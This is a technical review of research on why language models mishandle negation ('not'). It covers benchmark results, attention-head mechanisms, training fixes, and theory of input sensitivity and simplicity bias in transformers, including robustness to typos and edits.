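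The problem persists in models from 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks. One question in each pair is plain, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and the other adds "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Two of the benchmarks cover real-world facts, two cover fictional people described in accompanying documents, and two cover images.

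For each plain question that a model answered correctly, the team checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated version. The last column of the table shows how many of the changed answers were of the right kind, such as another city in place of Madrid.

| Model | Plain questions right | Same answer under negation | Changed answer | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
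| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 61% | 39% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 53% | 47% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 37% | 63% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 47% | 53% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 39% | 71% | 29% | 87% |
| OLMo 3-7B-Instruct | 32% | 54% | 46% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 52% | 48% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 40% | 60% | 95% |

The figures for Llama and OLMo cover only the four text benchmarks, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Within the Gemma family, larger models repeated themselves less often, the opposite of the trend Truong and colleagues found.

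Remembered facts can't explain all of this repetition, because the prompt can evidently support an old answer too. In the benchmarks about fictional people, a model can find the answer only in the documents it receives. On one of them, SynthWorlds, Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated 65% of its correct answers, compared with 34% on PopQA, which covers real-world facts.

Models repeated an answer more often when they had given it a higher probability on the plain question. This pattern held on average across the six open-weight models, though its strength varied by model. Yoon and colleagues consider it surprising, since a model that gives the right answer a high probability has also identified the answer to avoid.

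Models also tend to favour one answer when a question is negated. For example, a model might usually answer "Paris" when asked what is *not* the capital of a country, which is right for Spain but wrong for France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the one they favoured under negation.

### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

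A model could answer this question correctly almost every time by naming a famous city at random, but it is hard to tell what the user wants. People usually ask a question to learn something, and the name of a city that isn't the capital of Spain would tell them almost nothing. A careful reader might suspect a typo, perhaps "not" for "now". So a model that answers "Madrid" may have failed to process the "not", or it may have answered the question the user probably meant to ask.

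Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to screen the questions. They told it to reject questions with bad grammar or unclear negations, but to accept unusual questions and those with many right answers. Three members of the team checked samples of the questions and of one model's answers. The team did not test any people, so there is no human repetition rate for comparison.

The link with confidence fits both explanations. A high probability for "Madrid" makes that answer harder to override. Models are also probably most confident about well-known facts, and people are perhaps least likely to sincerely ask for a wrong answer about those. A request such as "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain" would help to separate the two explanations, because "Madrid" would clearly be an error.

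Earlier tests had similar problems. For sentences of the form "The capital of X is not ___", BERT's top choices included "listed" and "known". Kassner and Schütze accept these as appropriate, since people seldom write that the capital of a country is not Paris. One test set in *Life after BERT* (2022), taken from research on human readers, separates simple sentences such as "Salmon is not a dog" from more natural ones. Truong and colleagues also cite Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), who concluded that earlier studies had underestimated models' grasp of negation and that the poor results were due more to the context of the test sentences.

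### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The wording of a negation can matter a great deal even when its literal meaning stays the same. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences about what is probable in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. In one item, they told the models that Savir must be at the party, then asked either "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" or the same question with "not correct" in place of "incorrect". The expected answer to both is "no".

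Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% with a negative prefix (in "incorrect" or "invalid") and 33.6% with "not". Of the 29 models, 25 did better with the prefix. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Right with prefix | Right with "not" | "Yes" answers with prefix | "Yes" answers with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
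| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 69.5% | 44.6% | 23.1% | 34.9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 17.5% suggests a consistent interpretation rather than confusion. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that he will be there?" often invites agreement, and answering "yes" means that it is correct. On that reading, the right response is to answer as if the "not" were missing. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but score that answer as wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least, the low score is probably due more to the question's wording than to any inability to process negation.

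The rhetorical reading doesn't explain everything, though. "Does it not follow that…?" lowered average accuracy to 29%, but "Is it not probable that…?" lowered it only to 57%, even though it can be just as rhetorical. Hasan and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the results don't show how well the same models would do with it on.

The best models can apply "not" accurately when the prompt defines it. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of rules and told them how to interpret "not". For instance, if a timetable lists no night bus, then under one interpretation there is none, while under another it is unknown whether there is one. Two frontier models got every item in the main test right, while open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%. Since the prompt defined "not", ambiguity alone is less likely to explain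 the smaller models' failures.

### A shift in the right direction that is too small

Small models also fail on ordinary negations. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used openings such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and paired each with a positive version that has "indeed" in place of "not". The test has 162 questions in four wordings each, for 648 pairs. The six models have about 7 to 9 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, so the errors can't come from an effort to be helpful.

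Zhou and colleagues compared the scores that a model gives to two possible answers, such as "dog" and "frog", before it turns them into probabilities:

lead of "dog" = score("dog") − score("frog")

The answer to the negated prompt is right if this lead is above zero. The team also checked whether the lead is larger with "not" than with "indeed", even if it is still negative. They called the share of pairs that pass this second test *sensitivity*. The scores in this example are invented.

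| Prompt | Score of "frog" | Score of "dog" | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 7 | 6 | −1 |

Adding "not" moves the scores four points in the right direction, but "frog" still scores higher. If these were the only two options, the probability of "dog" would rise from under 1% to 27%. The model therefore counts as sensitive to the negation but still gives the wrong answer.

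The real models often do this. The last column of the next table shows what happened when the team switched off part of each model's attention.

| Model | Positive prompts right | Negated prompts right | Lead shifts the right way | Negated prompts right, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
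| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Using several acceptable answers for each prompt instead of one made little difference. Accuracy on negated prompts was then 53% to 64%, so the low scores don't come from choosing "dog" rather than another animal as the answer.

The high sensitivity is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. On the positive prompts, models rate "frog" as much more likely than "dog", so almost anything that made a model less sure of "frog" would raise the relative score of "dog". A model could therefore pass the test if "not" merely flattened its probabilities, without favouring animals outside the excluded class. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with random pairs of words to rule out chance, and found much smaller shifts. That doesn't rule out flattening,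 because the random pairs have no such difference in probability for flattening to reduce.

### Attention that restores the usual answer

Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the errors to attention heads in the second half of the model. Earlier layers move the scores towards "dog", but certain later heads, which the team calls *shortcut attention heads*, then bring back the ordinary association between "amphibian" and "frog" regardless of the "not".

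To test this, the researchers restricted attention from a chosen layer onward, so that each position could draw information only from itself and from a contentless marker at the start of the text. Heads already direct 64% to 80% of their attention to these two places, so the restriction shouldn't disrupt the model too much. The feed-forward networks worked as usual.

In Llama-3.1, restricting attention from layer 17 of 32 onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. Accuracy on positive prompts had almost reached its normal level by that layer. This is good evidence that late attention makes some answers wrong. But the restriction closed only a fifth to two fifths of the accuracy gap between negated and positive prompts, depending on the model. The team also chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts it used to measure the gains, so the reported gains are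 somewhat larger than they would be on new prompts.

Zhou and colleagues think an accuracy near 50% reflects a bias towards the usual answer, though it could also mean that the models were guessing between the two answers. They looked for the origin of this bias in versions of OLMo-2 saved during training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then recovered and levelled off. The scores already shifted in the right direction early in training, which suggests that the model learned the common associations before it learned to overrule them.

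### Suppressing "Y" or constructing "not Y"

A model could work out "an animal that is not an amphibian" in two ways. With *suppression*, it raises the scores of all animals, then lowers those of amphibians such as frogs and newts. With *construction*, it first forms an internal representation of "not an amphibian", perhaps close to "mammal", which directly raises the scores of suitable animals.

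Zhou and colleagues found signs of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and consider construction the more important. They describe the process in Llama as follows:

1. In the first few layers, attention carries information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the representation there whether the prompt contained "not" or "indeed".
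2. Around layer 14, attention carries the combined result to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Blocking attention in these layers sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts.
3. What attention delivers there already resembles an opposite. Translated into words, the output for "not gas" favours "solid", and the output for "not located near the ocean" favours "inland". The same output lowers the scores of words related to the negated phrase, so that "not Europe" counts against "Europeans".
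4. Feed-forward networks, roughly in layers 17 to 25, turn the opposite into particular answers. After "solid", for example, they favour "metal" and "silver".

The evidence that information travels along this route is fairly strong, because blocking it changes the answers. The evidence for ranking construction above suppression is weaker. It comes mainly from using a language model to check the ten most favoured words at each of nine layers for any connection with "not Y". The model found a connection for more than 80% of the prompts, and suppressed words related to "Y" for more than 30%. But "not in Asia" covers far more words than "Asia" does, so nearly any European or American place name could count as evidence for construction, while only words about Asia count for suppression. Running the same search on the positive prompts would have shown how many matches to expect by chance.

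The evidence for the fourth step comes from few cases. The team inspected about 20 prompts by hand and in eight of them found components that clearly favoured suitable answers.

Yoon and colleagues describe a process with more suppression in it. They studied four models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, using questions on which the negation had succeeded:

1. In early layers, the negation affects the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". From there its effect reaches the end of the prompt in the middle layers. The direct path from "not" to the end has almost no effect.
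2. At the end of the prompt, the negation shifts the model's representation in much the same direction whatever the question. The shift seems to act as a general signal and doesn't yet specify an answer such as "Paris".
3. Heads that had retrieved "Madrid" now pay less attention to "Spain", which weakens the original answer. Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
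4. Certain neurons in the feed-forward networks favour particular members of that category, such as Paris. They favour similar candidates even when the original answer is different, which accounts for the favourite answers described above.

When the team restored five of these heads and 256 of the neurons to their states from the plain question, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in 56% of cases. The general signal in the second step is much clearer in Gemma than in the other models. Removing it at a layer fixed in advance raised the share of original answers from 5% to 42% in Gemma 3 12B, but only from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5-9B, and it had no effect in Llama 3.1-8B. The best layer differs between models, so this comparison may understate the effect in Qwen and Llama.

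These neurons also seem to work largely by suppressing the original answer, although Yoon and colleagues describe them as promoting alternatives. Doubling the neurons' response to the negation cut the probability of the original answer by a factor of nearly 4,000 on average. The probability of the alternative also fell, by a factor of about three.

### Why the process fails

In failed cases the same changes occur but are weaker. One head in Gemma 3 12B reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its answer. Yoon and colleagues then artificially strengthened the process in 606 cases where the answer had been repeated. Doubling the neurons' response left 59% of the answers unchanged. Removing what the five most relevant heads contributed from words like "Spain" left 95% unchanged, so weak suppression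 by those heads can't be the main reason for the failures.

They also tested whether failures occur because those heads support the original answer more strongly to begin with, which would have explained the link with confidence. None of the four models showed this pattern, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was weaker in the failed cases. Nobody has yet found the mechanism inside the models that links high confidence to repetition.

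According to both studies, the models process the "not", but something else outweighs its effect. Zhou and colleagues attribute the error to separate heads that work against the negation, while Yoon and colleagues attribute it to a correction that is too weak or that favours the answer it should exclude. Both explanations could be true. A late head that brings back "frog" and a retrieval head that keeps attending to "Spain" may be doing much the same thing. Testing the same heads on both kinds of prompt would show whether they are.

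The different prompts may explain why one team found mostly construction and the other mostly suppression. "Not an amphibian" names the class it excludes, and other kinds of animals are familiar alternatives. "Not the capital of Spain" excludes a single city without naming it and has no natural opposite, so a model can construct little beyond "some other city". The teams also used different models. Zhou and colleagues studied models without instruction training, while Yoon and colleagues studied models with it. Both studies included Llama 3.1-8B, but in different versions.

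Neither account is likely to cover every negated sentence. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found that a small group of attention heads in GPT-2, a much older model, seemed to carry the effect of negation. Switching them off made the model less sensitive to negation on the study's own sentences but more sensitive on a second test set.

### Training models to respond to "not"

Since BERT, researchers have tried to correct the problem through training. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) applied *unlikelihood training* to negation. This method lowers the probability of the wrong word in a negated sentence, but it doesn't teach the model which word to use instead.

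Yoon and colleagues propose a method that starts from the model's own response to the negation and enlarges it. For each token, the training target is

target score = plain score + *β* × (negated score − plain score)

With *β* = 1, the target is what the model already does. The method uses the smallest *β* at which another token leads the original answer by as much as the original answer led on the plain question. A more confident original answer therefore needs a larger correction. In this invented example, Madrid leads by 4 on the plain question.

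| | Madrid | Paris | Lead of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the plain question | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Score on the negated question | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Target score with *β* = 2.67 | 4.7 | 8.7 | +4 |

The team trained Gemma 3 12B on about 15,000 pairs of questions from PopQA, with a penalty for changing its answers to the plain questions. The next table compares the new method with unlikelihood training and two other common methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to give an alternative answer, which the team took from another question of the same type. *Preference training* trains it to prefer that alternative to the original answer. Variety is low when a model keeps giving the same answer to one type of question. The first column covers PopQA, and the next three cover the five benchmarks not used for training.

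| Training | Changed answers, PopQA | Changed answers, others | Of the right kind, others | Variety, others | Average on four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 47% | 97% | 80% | 78.0% |
| New method | 97% | 85% | 98% | 76% | 77.7% |
| Unlikelihood | 100% | 89% | 58% | 84% | 78.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 87% | 99% | 39% | 77.0% |
| Preference training | 100% | 99% | 53% | 84% | 77.4% |

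All four methods made the model change its answer far more often. After unlikelihood or preference training, nearly half of the changed answers on the other benchmarks were of the wrong kind. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers were of the right kind, but the model kept giving the same few. When the original answer was already the one it tended to give, the model changed it in only 19% of cases, down from 34% before training. Only the new method avoided both problems.

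Yoon and colleagues report that the new method raised that rate from 34% to 40%, and the rate for all other questions from 53% to 67%. These rates can't average to the 85% or 97% in the table, so they must come from a different set of questions or a different calculation. The size of the improvement for favourite answers is therefore uncertain.

On all six benchmarks in this experiment, the model has to give something other than the usual answer, so the results don't show whether the training would help with a negated film review or a negated condition in a mathematics problem. There, a model must work out what follows from the "not" and can't just name something else. The training could also make a model less useful to someone who typed "not" by mistake, because the model would answer "Paris" when the user wanted "Madrid".

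## Do models ignore small changes too readily?

A model that answers "Madrid" with or without a "not" in the question gives the same output for two slightly different inputs. That would be correct if the inputs differed only by a typo. Models may generally tend to use rules whose output rarely changes when the input changes slightly, which would help them with noise and hurt them with negation. This tendency would apply to every task and every kind of small change, whereas shortcut heads explain some errors with "not" in particular models.

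### Counting the changes that matter

*Input sensitivity* is the number of separate small changes to an input that would each change the correct output. Suppose a sentence has one opinion word, "clean" or "dirty", and two places where "not" can appear. The correct label is positive for "clean" and negative for "dirty", reversed once for each "not".

| Sentence | Correct label | Label from the opinion word alone |
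|---|---|---|
| It is true that the room was clean. | Favourable | Favourable |
| It is true that the room was dirty. | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| It is true that the room was not clean. | Unfavourable | Favourable |
| It is not true that the room was clean. | Unfavourable | Favourable |
| It is not true that the room was not clean. | Favourable | Favourable |

Any one of three changes to the top sentence would reverse its correct label: swapping the opinion word, or inserting a "not" in either of two places. Its sensitivity is therefore 3, and each further place for a "not" would add one. A rule based only on the opinion word has a sensitivity of 1, however many places there are for a "not".

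The simpler rule can still do well on ordinary text. It is right on every sentence with zero or two "not"s and wrong on every sentence with one. If each of the two places has a "not" in 5% of sentences, independently of the other, the rule's accuracy on ordinary sentences would be 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Its accuracy would be zero on a test made by inserting one "not" into each plain sentence.

For a string of ones and zeros, the definition is

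sensitivity of *f* at *x* = number of positions *i* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x* with item *i* changed)

The average over all strings is the *average sensitivity* of *f*. The most sensitive function is *parity*, which depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd. Changing any item reverses the parity, so its sensitivity equals the length of the string.

A task and a model each have a sensitivity. A task's sensitivity counts changes to the correct answer, and a model's counts changes to its own answer. If the model's is lower than the task's, the model must be missing some changes that matter. If it is higher, the model must be reacting to some that don't. Even when the two numbers match, the model may be reacting to the wrong changes. (Zhou and colleagues used the word "sensitivity" for something else, a shift in a model's scores in the right direction.)

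### The sensitivity of real tasks

Real texts need a more careful count, which Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) developed in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*. Their measure allows changes to whole groups of words, because replacing one adjective in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" seldom reverses the review but replacing all three can. It also gives more weight to changes that are likely in real text. A language model called XLNet proposed ten replacements for each group of words, and RoBERTa, fine-tuned for most of the tasks, labelled the results. If the labels are simply +1 and −1, and a share *q* of the replacements reverse the label, that group contributes

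variance = 4*q*(1 − *q*)

A group of words contributes 1 when half of its replacements reverse the label and 0 when none do. The sensitivity of a text is the largest total that any division into separate groups gives. A place where only one sentence in twenty has a "not" would add 0.19 instead of 1.

The review with the three adjectives scored 0.93. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scored 1.88, because three changes each reversed RoBERTa's label. One produced "Not a funny story, just bad behavior", and another replaced "funny" with "bleak".

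Hahn and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of 15 tasks. Sentiment analysis and other simple classification tasks scored low, while inference, paraphrase and pronoun puzzles scored highest. In one inference item, the first text says that Steve Jobs resigned from Apple and the second says that he worked there. Five separate changes reversed the label. Two of them changed names: one replaced "Steve Jobs" with "Chris Cook" in the first text, and the other replaced "Apple" with "Google" in the second.

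They then compared each task's sensitivity with how much three models improved on always guessing the most common label. The correlation was −0.71 for a model that averages word representations and −0.82 for an *LSTM*, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time. For RoBERTa, which had already learned from large amounts of text, it was −0.05. High sensitivity therefore made tasks hard for the simple models but not, on this evidence, for RoBERTa.

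Within the sentiment task, however, RoBERTa was less accurate on the more sensitive reviews. That result may be partly circular, since the sensitivity estimates came from RoBERTa's own labels, and a review that RoBERTa labels poorly is likely to look sensitive. But human labels for 60 of the reviews gave similar estimates, with a correlation of 0.85, so poor labelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

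### What networks learn first

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks built on attention. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) tested whether transformers tend to have low sensitivity even before training. They gave the networks random weights, fed in strings of 20 bits and measured how often changing one bit changed the output. For a function picked at random from all possible functions, this would happen about half the time. With weights drawn from a wide range, it happened rarely in transformers and much more often in LSTMs. With the starting weights that engineers normally use, sensitivity was low in both kinds of network and slightly lower in transformers.

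The team then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. The networks became more sensitive as they fitted more of the examples. When they had fitted all of them, the transformers had learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. Sensitivity also rose during training on two collections of film reviews, as one would expect if a model learns opinion words before what reverses them. The saved versions of OLMo-2 also fit this order, because their accuracy on negated prompts fell early in training and recovered later.

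On the film reviews, however, the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs, which Bhattamishra and colleagues report as a result against their hypothesis. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, did find a difference on two tasks that compare sentences. On one task, disturbing a single token reversed the label 0.2% of the time for a RoBERTa-type model and 15% of the time for an LSTM. On the other, which uses the Quora questions, the figures were 3% and 9%. But the researchers disturbed a token by adding random numbers to its internal representation, which is not the same as misspelling it or inserting a "not".

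*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), an earlier study of simple networks, describes a more extreme preference. Several features of an artificial dataset each predicted the label perfectly, and the networks relied entirely on the simplest one and didn't learn the others. In real reviews, opinion words don't predict the label perfectly, so a model can still improve during training by learning about "not". The improvement is small when negations are rare, as in the example above, where learning them could correct only 9.5% of the answers.

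### Why very sensitive functions are hard to learn

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain part of this preference mathematically. Attention averages information from many positions, so in a text of *n* tokens a typical token contributes only about 1/*n* of the average, and changing it hardly affects the result. To compute parity, where changing any one token can reverse the answer, a transformer has to magnify these tiny differences.

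It can do this with *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread. If the numbers are almost equal, rescaling hugely magnifies the small differences between them. But the numbers stay almost equal only if the model's weights have very precise values. A tiny change in the weights reduces the magnification and changes many of the model's answers.

Researchers often picture training as a walk downhill, where height is the model's error. A set of weights that computes parity lies at the bottom of a narrow shaft, which training is unlikely to find. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for very long inputs, the ground around a solution has a minimum steepness. For yes-or-no outputs, this minimum is roughly the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length, less a term that shrinks as the model's representations grow wider. The table shows this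 calculation for 1,000 items.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all the items | 1,000 | 1 |
| Whether there are more ones than zeros | about 25 | 0.025 |
| One opinion word and one "not" | 2 | 0.002 |

In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, steepness rose steadily with length for parity. For three less sensitive functions, it was far lower and barely rose. The pair also trained transformers on some of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function, and had them label the rest. The functions the transformers learned were less sensitive than the originals, and new transformers trained to reproduce the learned functions had lower steepness.

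Working in steps removes the difficulty. If a model writes down the parity so far after each bit, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. With this method, steepness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. A model might handle a long chain of negations in the same way. For a single "not", this theory doesn't predict that working in steps would help.

The theorem also covers only transformers that read the whole input at once, as BERT does, and give a single output. It describes the loss landscape but not the path training takes through it.

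### Why one "not" is a different problem

The lower limit on steepness for an opinion word and one "not" is close to zero, so the theorem doesn't predict that a transformer will struggle with them. Experiments suggest that transformers can learn even harder rules of this kind. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 40 bits in which the label was the parity of only four. This is the same function as an opinion word with three places for a "not". The transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on new strings, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs did little better than chance.

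The four bits always stood in the same positions, and each was 1 half the time, whereas a "not" in a real sentence can appear almost anywhere and is usually absent. On similar tasks with strings of varying length, transformers did no better than LSTMs. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can learn a rule this sensitive, but not that it will do so from ordinary text.

A newer theorem does cover functions of a few positions. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights will almost certainly have some inputs whose output no single change can reverse. When the label depends on one opinion word and one "not" in fixed positions, either of two single changes reverses the label of any input. A transformer with random weights will therefore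 almost certainly not compute this function either, if inputs are long enough.

But it also rules out copying the first item of the input, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. The proof leaves out the small constant that practical versions of layer normalisation include to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that with this constant, once inputs are long enough, the only functions a transformer can compute with a fixed margin of confidence are those that always give the same answer. Results about such extreme lengths can't explain why a model completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog".

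### Noise and meaning in programming problems

Ismailov and Asanova tested directly whether large models can tell noise from meaning, using 50 programming problems. They deleted text, swapped decisive words such as "max" and "min", and replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones. They made each edit once with the original function name and once with the neutral name "solved". They collected 11,853 programs from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three reasoning models from the same companies. The table shows how many programs passed the tests for the original problem.

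| Edit | Original function name | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Obscure term | 56% | 46% |
| Decisive word swapped | 46% | 34% |

Ismailov and Asanova conclude that models tolerate lost text too well and ignore changes of meaning too often. But the models failed some problems even before the text was edited. If they failed the same problems again after a swap, about half of the programs that would have passed without the swap still passed.

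A single swap probably had a smaller effect, because the swaps accumulated. For most models, the pass rate had fallen below 30% by the last swap, so it must have been above its average after the first few.

The function name complicates these results. If a function is called "findMaximum" and the edited text asks for the smallest value, the prompt contradicts itself, and a model that follows the name hasn't simply overlooked a word. Fewer programs passed the old tests with the neutral name, which avoids this conflict. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the table shows a gap of 12 points for swapped words, while the step-by-step results show a gap of 3 to 6.

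Another explanation is that the models had memorised the problems. Even the neutral version kept clues, such as the list of inputs, from which a model could recognise a familiar problem. A model that writes the right program from a prompt with most of its text missing is probably relying on parametric memory, which may also be why it overlooks "min" in a familiar problem. If models generally tend to ignore small changes, they would make the same errors in newly written problems, which the study didn't include.

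The old tests are also a poor measure of whether a model detected the change. A program can fail them because it solves the new problem or because it is broken, and one that passes may still be a reasonable answer to the changed problem. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". When "phonemes" replaced "characters", all six models still split the text at the spaces. Ismailov and Asanova count this as ignoring the edit, but many programmers would do the same, since a text contains no phonemes to count. The models also had to return code rather than a clarifying question.

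The reasoning models were no better at noticing changes. Under the neutral name, they passed the old tests 4.0 points more often than the ordinary models after obscure terms and 1.6 points more often after swapped words, though the second difference could be chance. Their written explanations often changed a lot as the obscure terms accumulated, but more than half of those that changed most still came with a program that passed the old tests.

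Despite these weaknesses, the experiment suggests that the models do not ignore all small changes equally. They responded to the swaps too rarely, but far more often than to deleted text.

### Too steady or too sensitive

A model cannot handle both typos and negation correctly if it treats all small changes alike. "The pool is now open" and "the pool is not open" differ by one letter. A model that ignores every one-letter change will be wrong about whether the pool is open in one of these cases, but it will fail on ordinary typos if it changes its answer after every such edit.

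Training on noisy text can make this problem worse. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers trained on strings with randomly flipped bits, whose labels came from the clean strings. The rule that best predicts those labels from noisy strings may differ from the true rule. Suppose the true rule is to answer "yes" only if three particular bits are all ones, and noise flips each bit 30% of the time. When all three are ones in the noisy string, the chance that they were also all ones in the clean string is 0.7³, or about 34%. "No" is the better guess even then, so the best rule is to answer "no" every time.

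The team generated 3,200 random rules that each depended on five to eight bits. The best rule for noisy strings was usually less sensitive than the true rule, and never more sensitive. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, but they did worse on clean ones as the gap in sensitivity between the two rules grew. They still learned some true rules from noisy data, including parities of a few bits, for which the true rule is also the best one for noisy strings.

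These failures alone don't prove a preference for low sensitivity, because a model that simply fits noisy data well will also learn the wrong rule. Peters and colleagues built a case in which the true rule and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate on the noisy strings. The transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule. They learned the true rule when training also rewarded sensitivity, but only if the reward was about the right strength. The reward usually failed in another case, where the less sensitive rule was much more accurate on noisy strings.

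Data augmentation could cause a similar problem. If a program that adds typos sometimes turns "now" into "not" and keeps the old label, the model learns that "not" is unreliable. But the effect in these experiments depends on fairly high noise rates, and Peters and colleagues point out that natural data may not be that noisy. A few accidental uses of "not" among thousands of real ones should do little harm.

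Lower sensitivity doesn't protect a model from every kind of disturbance either. Vasudeva and colleagues trained an image classifier to be less sensitive, and it coped better with noisy and blurred pictures. But *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that robustness to most deliberate attacks improved when the model's function was more complex. These results are for images, so they don't show how a model would handle misspelled words.

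A model can also have a low average sensitivity to changes and still react strongly to a few words. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) measured how much each token in a 256-token text influenced the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and a Gemma model. Only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they accounted for at least half of it. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential. A model can therefore react strongly to a "not" if it is one of these few tokens.

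### What the theory predicts for each kind of change

If models simply preferred to keep their answers, they would do so after all three kinds of change. The results only partly fit.

| Change | Prediction | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | The answer stays the same, correctly | BERT changed 4% of its sentiment labels in *FLUKE*, but typos in 10% of words lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 13 to 24 points in Zhu and colleagues' tests |
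| New name that doesn't affect the answer | The answer stays the same, correctly | New names lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points in MemoReason |
| New name that decides the answer | The model repeats its old answer | BERT failed 35% of such tests on Quora questions, but more than four fifths of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors in MemoReason were not the old answer |
| "Not" that reverses the answer | The model repeats its old answer | Models repeated 37% to 71% of their correct answers in Yoon and colleagues' tests |

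Negation best fits the idea that models ignore small changes too readily, but BERT can't have ignored all small changes equally. The *FLUKE* figures imply that it changed its label on at least 53 − 22.9 = 30.1% of the negated film reviews, compared with 4% of the misspelled ones. That is at least seven times as often, though still not often enough for the negated reviews.

When a changed name decides the answer, the errors suggest a different weakness. A model that ignored the new name would repeat the old answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually made some other mistake. So it had detected the change but failed to work out the new answer.

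The theory does worst on typos, where it predicts the fewest errors. One reason is that it counts changes to tokens, and fragmentation turns one wrong letter into several changed tokens. Many tests also misspell several words at once. For random strings of bits, Peters and colleagues give a limit on what noise can do:

share of answers that change ≤ *p* × average sensitivity

where *p* is the chance that noise changes any one bit. With *p* = 0.1, a function with an average sensitivity of 1 changes at most 10% of its answers, but one with a sensitivity of 5 can change up to half. The limit doesn't carry over exactly to text, but it fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation of why typos do more harm in mathematics problems than in reading passages. It doesn't explain why wrong keys did even more harm on PIQA, the questions about everyday physical tasks, than on GSM8K.

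A task's sensitivity is also different from a model's brittleness. Hahn and colleagues count changes that produce another plausible text with a different correct label. A misspelling doesn't change the correct label, and it produces text that may be rare in training data, so it adds nothing to the task's sensitivity. A model can learn a task's low sensitivity on correctly spelled text and still behave erratically on a misspelling such as "expkains". An experimenter could test whether the preference for low sensitivity offers any protection against typos by repeating Vasudeva and colleagues' measurements with misspelled words in place of random numbers. The test would check whether the models that are steadiest on clean text also lose the least accuracy when typos are added.

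## Do the three kinds of change share a cause?

Each explanation so far fits some kinds of change better than others, but a single weakness could still cause all the failures. If so, training a model to cope with one kind of change should help it with the others, and all three kinds should disturb the same parts of the model.

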